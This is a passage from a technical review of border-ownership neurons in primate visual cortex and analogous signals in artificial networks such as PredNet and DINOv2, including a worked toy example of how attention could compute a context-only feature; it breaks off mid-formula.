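In 2010, Nan Zhang and von der Heydt tested which parts of a square influence a border ownership neuron. They broke the outline into eight fragments, four edges and four corners, and placed one edge in the receptive field. They showed the other seven in every possible combination, which let them estimate each one's effect. In the neuron that von der Heydt illustrates, nearly all the fragments on the preferred side raised the response to the edge, and those on the other side lowered it, even when the fragments were far outside the receptive field.

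When the same fragments appeared without an edge in the receptive field, the neuron did not respond. Context therefore acts more like a volume control than like a second input that can make the neuron fire. A simple way to write this is

$$r = d\,(1 + m)$$

where $d$ is the drive from the receptive field and $m$ is the effect of the context, positive for one side and negative for the other. If $d$ is zero, $m$ has nothing to multiply.

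This makes border ownership neurons more like the earlier feature for "grass with a rabbit nearby" than the one for "a rabbit somewhere else in the picture". Unlike the grass feature, they also respond to an edge with no context. Suppose the neuron in the table fires at 20 for the edge alone and 30 when the rest of a square is on its preferred side. Covering the edge removes all 30, and covering the rest of the square removes 10, so the local share defined earlier is 30/(30 + 10), or ¾. With the square on the other side, the neuron fires at 10. Covering the edge removes all 10, and covering the rest of the square raises the rate by 10, so the same neuron's local share falls to ½ in this picture.

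The effect depends on more than how much outline lies on each side of the edge. In a 2007 experiment, Fangtu Qiu and von der Heydt combined a square with three others so that people saw two crossed transparent bars instead of four squares. People see the inner edges as belonging to the bars, and the average border ownership signal in V2 changed sign to match. Rounding the corners of the squares made them look like separate objects again, and the signal switched back, even though the edge in the receptive field stayed the same throughout.

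### Signals that outlast the figure

Border ownership signals can also outlast their cause. Philip O'Herron and von der Heydt showed a square for half a second, then replaced it with two plain areas that met at the same edge, so that nothing in the image favoured either side. *Visual cortical processing* describes the signal as persisting for a second or more. The neurons can change faster than that. When the square instead jumped to the other side of the edge, the signal reversed with a time constant about 20 times shorter.

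In a further experiment, the square's edges lay outside the receptive field, and the ambiguous edge replaced the square before the monkey moved its eyes. The eye movement brought the receptive field onto the edge about half a second after the square had disappeared. On average, the 47 neurons responded according to which side had owned the edge while the square was present, although they had not responded to the square. No cause map of the image then on the screen could have identified the square as the reason, because the square was no longer in that image.

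### From squares to photographs

It is harder to tell which side of an edge belongs to an object in a photograph than in an image of a single square on a plain background, because objects overlap and because shadows and surface patterns produce edges that are not the outlines of anything. For *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*, Williford and von der Heydt (2016) selected points on the outlines of objects in photographs and placed them in the receptive fields of V2 neurons. To switch the side of the object, they rotated the photograph by 180 degrees around the point. Rotation also reverses the local contrast, so they made versions with inverted colours to compensate.

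In a photograph, the texture within the receptive field might itself reveal which side is the object. Williford and von der Heydt therefore also showed the small patch covering the receptive field on its own, with its edges fading into a plain background. These patches produced a small, brief signal, and most of the effect came from the rest of the photograph. About half of the neurons were selective for border ownership in the full photographs. The signal emerged within 70 milliseconds of the image appearing, about 30 milliseconds after the neurons began to respond.

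However, individual neurons were far from perfect. Of 65 selective neurons tested on an average of 43 points each, 13 indicated the same side in more than 80% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When researchers later compared two neurons on the same points, their signals had little in common. A border ownership neuron therefore provides a clue about where an object is, and different neurons seem to rely on different features of the scene. Describing one of these neurons as "the object is on the left" would exaggerate its reliability in photographs.

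### What the timing rules out

The signals that label an object's outline probably don't come from the areas that the monkey uses to recognise the object, because they appear too early. Those areas are in the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, where shape-selective neurons reach half of their full response at about 130 milliseconds. Border ownership signals for squares reach that point at about 68 milliseconds. If the signals depended on recognition, they should also arrive much later in photographs than for squares, but Williford and von der Heydt found that the two appeared equally early.

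Attention doesn't explain the effect either. When several objects are on the screen, border ownership signals also appear at the ones the monkey is ignoring, and are only slightly weaker there. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* (Zhu, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports selectivity even in two anaesthetised macaques. Of 621 V1 neurons, 21.4% responded differently to an identical edge depending on which side of it the square was on, which is close to the share in awake animals.

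Only 6% of the 621 neurons did so regardless of contrast. Zhu and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about one neuron in 20 would pass a test by chance. The 6% figure alone is therefore weak evidence that some V1 neurons signal border ownership independently of contrast. Their finding about neighbouring neurons is more convincing. In each of the four probe insertions, neurons at different depths tended to favour the same side, and their preferences formed a continuum. Border ownership in V1 therefore looks like a general tendency of the local circuit, with the "selective" neurons at the extremes.

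### Three proposed circuits

Information about the rest of the square has to reach the neuron that responds to its edge. Unlike a transformer, which uses self-attention, the brain has to carry this information along physical fibres, and their length and conduction speed limit which explanations are possible.

**Feedforward surround inhibition.** In the simplest proposal, signals travel only forward from the eye and are compared with their surroundings on the way. Supèr and colleagues built a model of this kind with three layers of spiking neurons. The first layer copies the image into two maps, one for the figure and one for the background. In each map, a second-layer neuron receives excitation from its own location and inhibition from every active first-layer neuron. The background usually covers more area, so it produces more inhibition and silences its own neurons, while those at the figure's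 location remain active. A third-layer neuron receives excitation from one second-layer neighbour and inhibition from another, so it fires at an edge only if the figure is on the excitatory side.

The model shows that border ownership doesn't require feedback, at least for simple shapes. Supèr and colleagues point out that in real brains, suppression from outside the receptive field can arrive very early, sometimes before the main response, and that switching off V2 leaves this suppression in V1 intact. But those experiments concerned surround suppression in general, which need not have the same source as border ownership.

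Recordings from V4 don't fit well with a purely forward flow. Input from V2 arrives mainly in the middle layers of V4, so a signal that V4 inherited from V2 should appear there first. Franken and Reynolds measured 685 neurons with probes that passed through all the layers, and 51.1% were selective for border ownership. Selectivity appeared after 75.8 milliseconds in the deep layers, compared with 94.7 in the middle layers and 97.7 in the upper ones. But when small rings were flashed in the receptive field, the middle layers responded first. So V4 does not simply copy the earliest border ownership signals from its main input. A purely forward flow also doesn't easily explain why the signal persists after a square disappears, because a network without loops has no obvious way to hold on to that information.

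Horizontal connections are fibres that run sideways between neighbouring neurons within one area. Information about a corner could spread along the outline from neuron to neuron until it reached the edge in question. Li Zhaoping proposed a model along these lines in 2005.

The main objection to horizontal fibres as the explanation is their speed. They conduct at about 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, so a signal takes 50 to 100 milliseconds to cross 10 millimetres of cortex. Feedback fibres, which run between areas, conduct at about 3 to 10 metres per second and would cover the same distance in 1 to 3 milliseconds. A 2007 estimate put the delay from horizontal conduction at 70 milliseconds or more for a square 8 degrees wide, but the observed delay was 30 milliseconds. Tadashi Sugihara and colleagues tested this in 2011 by placing the informative part of the figure at two distances from the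 receptive field. The signal came later at the greater distance, but the difference was much smaller than horizontal conduction would produce. Horizontal fibres may still contribute over short distances, but they are unlikely to explain the effect of a large square.

**Feedback from grouping cells.** The third proposal adds grouping cells, which nobody has yet observed. Each would collect signals from neurons that respond to edges arranged roughly in a ring, which is a crude test for an object. It would then amplify the responses of those same neurons through feedback. Every edge has two border ownership neurons, one connected to grouping cells on the left and one to grouping cells on the right. A square on the left activates the grouping cells there, which raise the response of the first neuron and lower the response of the second.

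Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur (2019), in *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes*, turned this idea into a model that runs on photographs. Leaving out its treatment of contrast and of different object sizes, the response of the neuron that prefers the left is

$$B_{\text{left}} = \frac{2S}{1 + e^{-(g_{\text{left}} - g_{\text{right}})}}$$

where $S$ is the strength of the edge and $g_{\text{left}}$ and $g_{\text{right}}$ are the feedback from grouping cells on each side. Swapping the two gives the response of its partner. If $S$ is 10 and the feedback is equal, both neurons respond at 10. If the feedback from the left is greater by 1, the responses become 14.6 and 5.4, which correspond to a border ownership index of 0.46. Without an edge, $S$ is zero and so are both responses, as in the experiment with fragments. The two responses always add up to $2S$, so one neuron gains what the other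 loses. Azadi, Didehvar and Franken (2025), in *Border ownership selectivity differs with cell class in visual area V4*, likewise suggest that inhibitory neurons play a role, since only one side can own an edge at a time.

The model of Hu and colleagues, which had fewer than ten adjustable parameters and no training, was consistent on 69% of the 2,205 points used to test V2 neurons in photographs. This was typical of the neurons, though some exceeded 90%. Ring-shaped templates alone also fail when two shapes overlap, because there are edges on both sides. An earlier version of the model handled overlap by adding T-junctions, the points where the outline of a partly hidden shape meets the outline of the shape in front.

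The best evidence for grouping cells comes from pairs of neurons. If two neurons receive feedback from the same cell, some of their spikes should coincide, but only when they respond to the same object and it lies on each neuron's preferred side. Anne Martin and von der Heydt found this pattern in 2015. Neurons up to 13 millimetres apart fired within 5 milliseconds of each other more often than expected by chance. Synchrony in V1 normally disappears at about 4 millimetres, roughly the maximum length of horizontal fibres there. The other two proposals do not predict this result. The result shows that the neurons share an input, but not where that input comes from.

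Attempts to find that source have so far failed. Alex Zhang and Shude Zhu looked for grouping cells in V4 by training monkeys to search an array of shapes while strips moved across the screen and hid some of them. A grouping cell should respond more strongly when the monkey is about to look at a hidden shape. On average, the 87 neurons they recorded responded more strongly when the monkey was about to look at a visible shape, but not when the shape was hidden. *Visual cortical processing* suggests looking next in the pulvinar, a structure beneath the cortex with connections to many visual areas, though this is speculation.

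Some form of fast feedback best explains how distant parts of an object affect the response to its edge, mainly because of the timing and the synchrony. A study of the layers of V1 offers some further support. Zhu and colleagues used small time differences between the spikes of neighbouring neurons to estimate how signals flowed between layers. Border ownership effects were larger when more of the flow ran from the layers that receive feedback and horizontal fibres to those that receive input from the eyes. This result is correlational, and it can't separate feedback from horizontal connections because both arrive in the same layers. Temporarily silencing a suspected source of feedback would be a more decisive test. If grouping cells there produce the signal, V2 neurons should still respond to the edge but lose their preference for one side.

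### What a receptive field map leaves out

A map of a neuron's classical receptive field shows where a stimulus can drive the neuron, but it doesn't fully describe what the neuron's firing indicates. For a border ownership neuron, a label based on the map would be "edge at this angle, in this place". This is accurate but omits which side of the edge the object is on, and switching the side can double or triple the response.

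A receptive field map is already a kind of causal map, since researchers make it by changing the input and recording the effect. They miss the influence of the square because they typically present one small stimulus at a time on an otherwise empty screen, and context affects a neuron only when something else is driving it. An attribution method that adds single patches to a blank image would miss this influence for the same reason. Starting with the complete picture and covering parts of it would reveal the influence.

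Even with a complete cause map, a single firing rate would be hard to interpret. The neuron in the table fires at 16 when the square is on its non-preferred side and at 12 when the square is on its preferred side, because the contrast differs. Comparing it with a partner neuron that has the same contrast preference but the opposite preferred side would resolve the ambiguity. Similarly, one feature's strength at one token may not be enough to tell what is elsewhere in the image.

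The identical-edge design could be adapted to the rabbit photograph by keeping one patch of grass fixed and moving the rabbit from the left of the patch to the right. Both versions would contain the same amount of rabbit, and any change in a feature at the patch would have to come from the rest of the picture. But a feature that signals a rabbit anywhere else in the picture would respond equally to both versions, so the experiment also needs a third version with no rabbit.

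## Do artificial networks develop border ownership without being taught about objects?

At least one artificial network does. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* (Ye, Wessel and Franken, 2025) repeated the physiologists' square experiments on PredNet, a network trained only to predict the next frame of driving videos, without object labels. Many of its units still responded differently to the same edge depending on which side the square was on.

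### How PredNet works

PredNet has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Each layer keeps a running representation $R$ and uses it to compute a prediction $\hat{A}$ of the layer's own input $A$. An error module then holds the difference, split into two halves:

$$E = \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(A - \hat{A}),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} - A)\big]$$

The first half is active where the input is stronger than predicted, and the second where it is weaker. In layer 0 the input is the video frame. Each higher layer receives the errors of the layer below, so only what the lower layer failed to predict travels upwards. Predictions depend on information passed down from each representation to the one beneath it. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, relate this design to predictive coding, a theory in which the cortex constantly predicts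 its input and passes on the errors.

The training videos came from cameras mounted on cars in Germany. They consisted of 4,114 ten-frame sequences at ten frames per second and 128 by 160 pixels. The training objective counted only the errors in the predicted pixels (layer 0).

Information about the far side of a square can reach a unit at its edge by two routes. It can come down from higher layers, which cover more of the image, or spread sideways within a layer, because each update of $R$ combines the previous states of neighbouring positions. These routes roughly correspond to feedback and horizontal connections in the cortex. Lotter and colleagues had already found signs that the downward route matters. Like many V1 neurons, error units in layer 1 respond less to a bar when it extends beyond their receptive field, presumably because the ends of a long bar make its middle predictable.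 Setting the feedback from layer 2 to layer 1 to zero reduced this suppression by a median of 16%.

### Selective units in the error modules

Ye and colleagues first mapped each unit's receptive field by showing a single black or white pixel at every position on a grey screen. They kept only the units whose field included the middle of the test edge and lay entirely within 20 pixels of it. The square was 50 pixels wide, so its other edges fell outside the field. They then showed the square on each side of the edge, in both contrasts and at ten orientations, and held each image still for 20 time steps. A unit counted as selective if its border ownership index, averaged over orientations, differed significantly from the values obtained by shuffling the side labels, a test that about 5% of units would pass by chance.

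In the error modules of layers 1 to 3, between 20% and 40% of candidates were selective. In layer 0 the share was 8.7% (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 12%). The representation modules of layers 1 and 2 also had more selective candidates than expected by chance. The increase after layer 0 resembles the pattern in the cortex, where selective neurons are less common in V1 than in V2 and V4.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 133 selective units in the error module of layer 2 are not all independent. PredNet is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every position, and two neighbouring candidates can be shifted copies of one unit.

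The shares also measure how consistent a unit's preference is, not how strong. Ye and colleagues illustrate strength with an example unit whose response to the non-preferred side was 56% of its response to the preferred side, well within the range for macaque neurons. Their index values aren't comparable with those from monkeys, because Ye and colleagues added 1 to every response before calculating the index. They did this because some PredNet units can have negative activity. At one time step, it reduced the example unit's index from 0.68 to 0.015.

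### What the network has to be trained on

In the most informative control, Ye and colleagues trained a new copy of PredNet on still sequences, made by repeating each frame of the same driving videos ten times. This network had no significant share of selective units in either kind of module. The architecture and exposure to street scenes are therefore not enough to produce selective units. A third copy, trained on moving videos at five frames per second instead of ten, did develop selective units.

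Ye and colleagues conclude that the need to predict changing input drives the effect. They suggest this is because the parts of an object usually move together, so knowing which pixels belong to the object helps with prediction. If an edge belongs to a car on its left, the edge will move with the car and cover or uncover the road on its right.

The control result has another possible explanation, however. After the first frame of a still sequence, the network can do well by copying that frame, which may require little information from distant parts of the image. Perhaps any task that forces a network to combine distant parts of an image would produce ownership signals, with or without motion. Training PredNet to fill in hidden regions of still frames would help test this.

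### Comparing the units with monkey neurons

The units kept their preferred side, on average, when Ye and colleagues varied the square's width from 10 to 80 pixels and moved its edge across a range of 56 pixels. The results for large squares are stronger evidence, because receptive fields in the error module of layer 2 averaged about 23 pixels across. A 10-pixel square could fit almost entirely inside one, so a unit could detect the object's side without any distant context. The preference also held across edge orientations. Some units significantly preferred object locations spanning about 150 degrees around the edge, as some V4 neurons do.

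Ye and colleagues also repeated the fragment experiment, in which the outline of a square is broken into eight pieces. A piece outside the receptive field influenced the response more when an edge was inside the field, and pieces on the non-preferred side generally suppressed the response more than pieces on the preferred side. Several pieces contributed, so the units were not relying on just one spot beside the edge.

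Unlike in monkeys, the influence often had the same sign on both sides and differed only in size. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because PredNet has no separate excitatory and inhibitory units, which may compete in the brain.

The signal also persisted without the square. After four time steps, Ye and colleagues replaced the square with two plain areas meeting at the same edge, and the units kept responding according to where the square had been. When a square appeared on the opposite side instead, the signal reversed quickly, as it does in monkeys. For comparison, they measured how fast the difference between the same units' responses to two simple patterns faded after the screen turned grey. The ownership signal had a significantly longer half-life, but the comparison is not perfectly matched because only the two-area display still has an edge to drive the units.

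Timing is harder to compare. Border ownership signals in the cortex appear within 100 milliseconds, the interval between two of PredNet's training frames, whereas the example unit's response began about halfway through the 20 time steps. PredNet therefore resembles the cortex much more in what its units respond to than in how quickly they respond. Ye and colleagues also could not test depth or eye movements, both of which affect border ownership signals in monkeys.

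### Removing the units

To find out whether the selective units help with prediction, Ye and colleagues fixed some of them at zero and measured the relative increase in error:

$$\frac{\text{error after removal} - \text{error before removal}}{\text{error before removal}}$$

They repeated this with candidates that had failed the selectivity test, and compared how steeply the error rose as they removed more units of each type. The test videos included 40 of a single moving square and 40 of one to five squares moving in random directions. In most modules, removing selective units raised the error significantly faster. The pattern remained when they matched the two groups on strength of response to the videos, so the difference wasn't simply due to the selective units being more active.

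On 41 driving videos that PredNet had not seen in training, the advantage appeared in the error module of layer 2. The effects were smaller on average, and the videos varied too much to compare matched groups precisely. The evidence that these units matter is therefore strongest for artificial squares, although the network learned from videos of real streets.

Even for squares, removing a whole unit doesn't show which part of its signal was useful. A unit that responds to an edge and is influenced by its surroundings may help predict motion in several ways, and signaling the side of the object may be only one of them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explanation for how ownership signals improve the predictions. One could test whether ownership matters more directly by leaving the units active but replacing each response with its average over the two possible sides of the object.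 If ownership matters, the predictions should get worse even though the units still signal the edge.

### Networks that learn from labels

Earlier attempts to produce border ownership in artificial networks mostly used supervised training, in which people supply the correct answers. Ye and colleagues review two such networks. One learned to separate handwritten digits from their background and developed units selective for border ownership. The other, a feedforward network trained to segment scenes, also developed some, but their preferences changed with the size of the object and seemed to depend on differences inside the receptive field. An unsupervised network trained on isolated objects did develop ownership signals, but its mechanism failed when a scene contained more than one object. *Early recurrence enables figure border ownership* (2019) describes a model whose designers built in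 pairs of ownership cells with opposite preferred sides instead of having the model learn them.

Supervised training can show what a type of network is able to compute. In *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026) trained three convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) on pictures of two overlapping rectangles. Each label identified the rectangle in front, which owns the shared border. None of these networks has feedback, so success would show that a single forward pass is enough for this task.

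Yip and colleagues trained the networks on complete outlines, then tested them on dashed ones to see how much of the outline they needed. Inception-v3 stayed above 95% correct as long as the gaps were no longer than the visible pieces, and ResNet-50 stayed near 90%. With gaps at least four times as long as the visible pieces, all three networks failed.

In a second test they divided the outlines into eight fragments and tried all 256 combinations. One fragment mattered far more than the others: a corner in the area where the rectangles overlap. Together with its counterpart on the other rectangle, it forms a T-junction. Yip and colleagues fitted this formula to the accuracy, $R$:

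$$R = \beta_0 + \sum_i d_i F_i + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij} F_i F_j + \gamma_1 N + \gamma_2 N^2$$

$F_i$ is 1 if fragment *i* is visible and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of visible fragments. The coefficient $d_i$ was large and positive for the corner, and slightly negative or near zero for the other seven fragments. Because $N$ is the sum of all the $F_i$, each $d_i$ only measures how a fragment compares with the general benefit of adding a fragment, so a slightly negative value doesn't mean the fragment made accuracy worse.

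Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of fragments ($\gamma_1$ = 0.050, $\gamma_2$ = 0.004). Yip and colleagues contrast this with monkey neurons, whose responses rise quickly with the first few fragments and then level off. They suggest that feedback and horizontal connections let the brain manage with less of the outline. But the linear rise could have a simpler cause. If you choose $N$ of the eight fragments at random, the chance of including the crucial corner is $N/8$. If accuracy depended only on that corner, and were 50% without it and 90% with it, average accuracy would rise by exactly five percentage points per fragment. The contrast also compares a network's percentage of correct answers with a neuron's firing rate, and these need not grow in the same way.

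The corner matters partly because of how the pictures were arranged. The right-hand rectangle was always lower than the left-hand one, and for any pair of outlines, the two possible answers differ only inside the overlap. A network could solve the task by checking which rectangle's corner is visible there. The networks did learn something that applies beyond rectangles, since they scored above chance on overlapping circles. But networks trained on outlines fell to about chance on filled rectangles, while those trained on filled rectangles did much better on outlines.

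Yip and colleagues show that feedforward networks can learn to report which shape is in front. Because they trained the networks to give that answer, their results provide little evidence about whether border ownership emerges without such training. They also did not test single units with a fixed edge, so the results provide little evidence about whether a unit's local response depends on a distant object. PredNet provides better evidence on both points.

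### Border concepts in DINOv2

DINOv2 also learned without labels, and it has features that specialise in edges. Fel and colleagues ranked its SAE features by their importance for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every part of an image. The top 50, which they call border concepts, were all active along the contours of objects, such as animal ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins.

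The border concepts' directions form a tight cluster. Fel and colleagues also found that, compared with random sets of features, the 100 most important segmentation features varied mainly along a few dimensions. The features important for classification and depth did so too, to some extent, so the pattern isn't specific to edges.

A feature that is active on a contour doesn't necessarily encode border ownership. A feature for any outline, a feature for outlines with the object on the left, and a feature for the tips of ears could all be active along the edge of a rabbit. Fel and colleagues describe where the border concepts are active and how their directions are related. But nobody seems to have published an identical-edge test of these concepts, which would settle whether they encode border ownership.

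This experiment would be easier to run on DINOv2 than on PredNet or a monkey. Researchers would not need to map a receptive field, because each patch token initially contains no information from outside its patch. They would still need both contrasts, for the same reason as in monkeys. But a negative result with plain squares would be weak evidence, because DINOv2 was trained on photographs and its border concepts might hardly respond to them.

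The closest existing work concerns surfaces instead of edges. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on 25 models, including DINOv2, to tell whether a patch belongs to the main object or the background. It excluded patches that contained both, where border ownership would matter. The probes were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on images that kept the objects' outlines but filled each region with a random texture or colour. Other versions swapped the two fillings. A patch's texture therefore didn't indicate which region it belonged to, yet the probes for all 25 models did better than simple guesses based on a region's size or position. Probes on untrained copies of the models did much worse on the original photographs.

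This is good evidence that training puts information about the rest of the image into a patch's token, including whether the patch belongs to an object. The result is closer to figure-ground modulation than to border ownership, and the model may not use the information the probes found.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trained a probe to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. The probe was right 87.5% of the time for DINOv2-Base and 82.9% for CLIP, against a baseline of 72.6%. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that this ability has a limited spatial range in larger DINO models. Pairing an edge patch with a patch on each side would nearly test border ownership, but the edge patch's own pixels might reveal the owner unless they stayed fixed while the object moved.

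The object-binding results also complicate the idea that prediction produces object signals. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by predicting hidden patches of still images, but the same-object probe performed poorly on it. In the figure-ground tests, models trained to fill in hidden patches did well as a group, but that group included models with other reconstruction targets. Knowing that a network was trained to predict may therefore not be enough to determine which signals it will develop.

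In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) hid the notch of a dart-shaped figure from BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in masked patches. BEiT usually completed the figure as a solid triangle. When the researchers reduced the output of one first-layer attention head to 0.3 of its normal strength, the predictions shifted towards preserving the notch. This shows that attention within a single forward pass can influence whether BEiT treats the notch as figure or ground. It doesn't prove that the head is dedicated to figure and ground, because changing such an early head could affect many later computations.

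PredNet shows that training for prediction can produce units whose response to a local edge carries information about a distant object, but large transformers may not use the same circuit. PredNet updates its units over many time steps, with feedback between layers, and developed ownership signals only when its training images moved. DINOv2 learned from still images and processes each one in a single forward pass, so if its border concepts encode ownership, the encoding probably arose in a different way.

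## How could a transformer compute a feature that is active beside the object?

A transformer can produce a feature like an "Elsewhere" concept with two ordinary operations. Self-attention sends a signal about the object to every token, and a later step subtracts whatever is present at the token itself. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show that such a feature is easy to build. It is not evidence that DINOv2 computes one this way.

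### Nine patches and one rabbit

Take an image of nine patches, one of which shows a rabbit. Suppose an earlier layer has computed a local rabbit detector $r_j$, which is 1 on the rabbit patch and 0 on the other eight. An attention head gives patch *j* the score $4r_j$, whichever patch is reading, and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{4r_j}}{\sum_k e^{4r_k}}$$

The rabbit patch contributes $e^4 = 54.6$ to the sum and each other patch contributes 1, so the total is 62.6. The rabbit patch therefore gets a weight of 54.6/62.6 = 0.87. If the head passes on the detector's value, every patch receives

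$$m = \sum_j a_j r_j = 0.87$$

The head writes $m$ in a direction of its own, so each token's vector now holds both $r$ and $m$. A unit then computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(m - 2r - 0.3)$$

| Patch | $m$ | $r$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, rabbit in the picture | 0.87 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Rabbit | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Any patch, rabbit painted out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activation map covers the eight background patches but not the rabbit. The cause map shows how the unit's activation at one background token changes when each of the nine patches is blanked out in turn. Blanking the rabbit lowers the activation from 0.57 to 0. Blanking any other patch, including the one under the chosen token, changes nothing because $r$ was already 0 there. The cause map therefore has a single bright patch, on the rabbit, and does not overlap the activation map.

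The same weights work in an image of realistic size, with 256 patches, when the rabbit fills 30 of them ($m$ = 0.88). If the rabbit fills only one patch, $m$ is 0.18, which is below the threshold of 0.3. A head with a score of $7r$ would raise it to 0.81.

The hole comes entirely from the term $-2r$. Without it, the unit would be active at 0.57 on all nine patches. The term lowers the unit's activity when there is a rabbit under the token, so the unit is also a case of encoded absence.

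### The SAE could do the subtraction

The unit computes a weighted sum, adds an offset and applies a ReLU, as an SAE's encoder does. So the model might supply only $m$ and $r$, and the SAE might combine them.

Sparsity would even encourage this. Each token's vector is a pair $(r, m)$, which is (1, 0.87) on the rabbit and (0, 0.87) on the background. An SAE with one feature for each number needs two active features on the rabbit patch and one on each of the other eight, or ten in total. If its features instead have the directions (1, 0.87) and (0, 1), it needs only one per patch, the first on the rabbit and the second on the background, or nine in total. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favours the second.

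In that dictionary, the feature with direction (0, 1) is active on the background but not on the rabbit, and it is inactive everywhere once the rabbit is removed. It therefore behaves like an "Elsewhere" concept, although the model represents only that the picture contains a rabbit and which patch shows it.

This makes the probe experiment suggested earlier more important, because it could tell whether the subtraction happens in the model or in the SAE.

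### What averaging can explain

Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence over the background is useful because DINOv2's classifier averages the patch tokens. In the nine-patch image, the unit's average is 8 × 0.57/9 = 0.51, while the local detector's is only 1/9 = 0.11. The advantage depends on the size of the rabbit:

| Rabbit patches out of nine | Average of local detector | Average of unit | Average of unit without $-2r$ |
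|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

The unit outperforms the local detector only when the rabbit is fairly small. If averaging is the reason "Elsewhere" concepts rank so high, they should rank highest for classes whose objects fill little of the frame. Anyone with the dictionary and a set of outlined objects could check this.

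The last column fits the explanation less well. A unit that is active everywhere, including on the rabbit, has a higher average at every size. Averaging therefore rewards a model for copying evidence to the background, but not for removing that evidence from the object.

Averaging also can't have shaped DINOv2's features, because the network had already finished learning when averaging was used. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, describes training a classifier on the frozen network and searching for the settings that gave the best accuracy. One of those settings was whether the classifier used the average of the patch tokens or only the class token.

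Averaging can still help explain why the classifier relies on these features once they exist. If the classifier's weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the feature's average. A feature's contribution to the class score is its weight times its average, so after that step the contribution is proportional to the square of the average. The unit in the one-patch case would then contribute about 21 times as much as the local detector, assuming their directions are at right angles and equally long.

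### What training might reward instead

Raghu and colleagues found direct evidence of spreading in networks that learn through an average. In vision transformers trained with averaged patch tokens, the final tokens matched their own part of the image much less clearly than in models trained with a class token. In the highest layer of the averaged models, a classifier given only ten labelled examples per class did about as well reading a single token as reading all of them pooled. Single patch tokens from the class-token models did poorly in the same test.

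*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) offers weak support for the same conclusion. In its test of locating the object from patch tokens, a small transformer trained with averaging scored 49.7% and a larger one with a class token scored 72.7%. The support is weak because the models also differ in size and patch width.

Besides averaging, another possible cause is a shortcut learned during training. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* tracked a ViT-B/16 as it trained on labels and recorded how often the patch most similar to the global representation lay inside the object's bounding box. The rate stayed between about 42% and 44% while accuracy rose, and was below a ResNet's throughout. The paper attributes this to a shortcut that arises because an image-level label doesn't specify where the object is, background patches are plentiful, and attention lets those patches absorb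 information from the object.

Two interventions support this account. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Using larger patches, which left proportionally fewer background tokens, raised the rate from 44% to 52% in a ViT-Base. The window result is more convincing, because a patch chosen at random would also land in the box more often when there are proportionally fewer background tokens.

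DINOv2 was trained without labels, using two main objectives. One compares class tokens from different crops of an image. The other hides some patches from a student network and trains it to reproduce the vectors that a teacher network, which receives the whole image, assigns to those patches. If a patch of lawn is hidden, the student cannot recover the exact blades of grass, but it can often infer from the visible patches that the image contains a rabbit. The student can therefore partly predict the teacher's vector for the lawn patch if that vector encodes the rabbit's presence. Since the teacher is a running average of past students, this component of the vector could reinforce itself over training.

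This is a conjecture, but it is practical to test. The DINOv2 team trained a version without the hidden-patch objective, which did almost as well at classification (85.3% against 85.8%) but worse at segmentation. If an SAE trained on that version had no "Elsewhere" concepts, that would strongly support the conjecture.

*DINOv2* reports that its smaller models, including DINOv2-B, were trained to imitate the largest one, without any hidden patches. If the version with registers that Fel and colleagues studied was trained the same way, it may have learned its "Elsewhere" concepts from a larger model. In that case, searching for their origin in the smaller model would be futile.

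### Occlusion and viewpoint

Fel and colleagues give two further reasons why off-object evidence might be useful, though they tested neither. It could remain available when something hides part of the object, and it could make the model less sensitive to viewpoint.

The occlusion argument works only if part of the object stays visible. If something hides the rabbit completely, the "Elsewhere" concept disappears too, as it did in the paper's own masking experiment. When an obstacle covers three of the rabbit's four patches, the local detector's average in the table above falls from 0.44 to 0.11, while the unit's rises from 0.38 to 0.51, because one visible patch is enough to attract most of the attention.

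Researchers could test the conjecture by covering more and more of the object in real photographs, with the "Elsewhere" concept either intact or set to zero. For comparison, they would remove a different feature that contributes equally to the class score when the object is uncovered. If the conjecture is right, accuracy should fall faster without the "Elsewhere" concept than without the other feature.

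The viewpoint argument looks weaker. Moving the rabbit to another patch changes neither average, because averaging ignores position. Turning the rabbit around changes which parts are visible, but the unit's information about the rabbit comes only from the local detector, so the unit can't compensate if that detector fails. This could be tested by photographing the same object from many angles and checking whether the class score varies more when the concept is missing.

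### Attention compared with cortical circuits

The nine-patch unit and a border ownership neuron both combine local content with distant context in their response at one place, but the two inputs have opposite roles. The neuron needs an edge in its classical receptive field, and context can only raise or lower its response to that edge. All of the unit's activity comes from context, and local content can only switch it off. The neuron would therefore not respond to a blank patch, while the unit stays at 0.57 there. An "Elsewhere" concept is better described as a signal for background that requires a figure somewhere.

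A transformer could also compute something closer to border ownership. Let $d$ be 1 where a patch contains a vertical edge. Using the position codes, one head could attend to patches on the left and another to patches on the right, producing $m_L$ and $m_R$. Then consider the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2d + m_L - m_R - 1)$$

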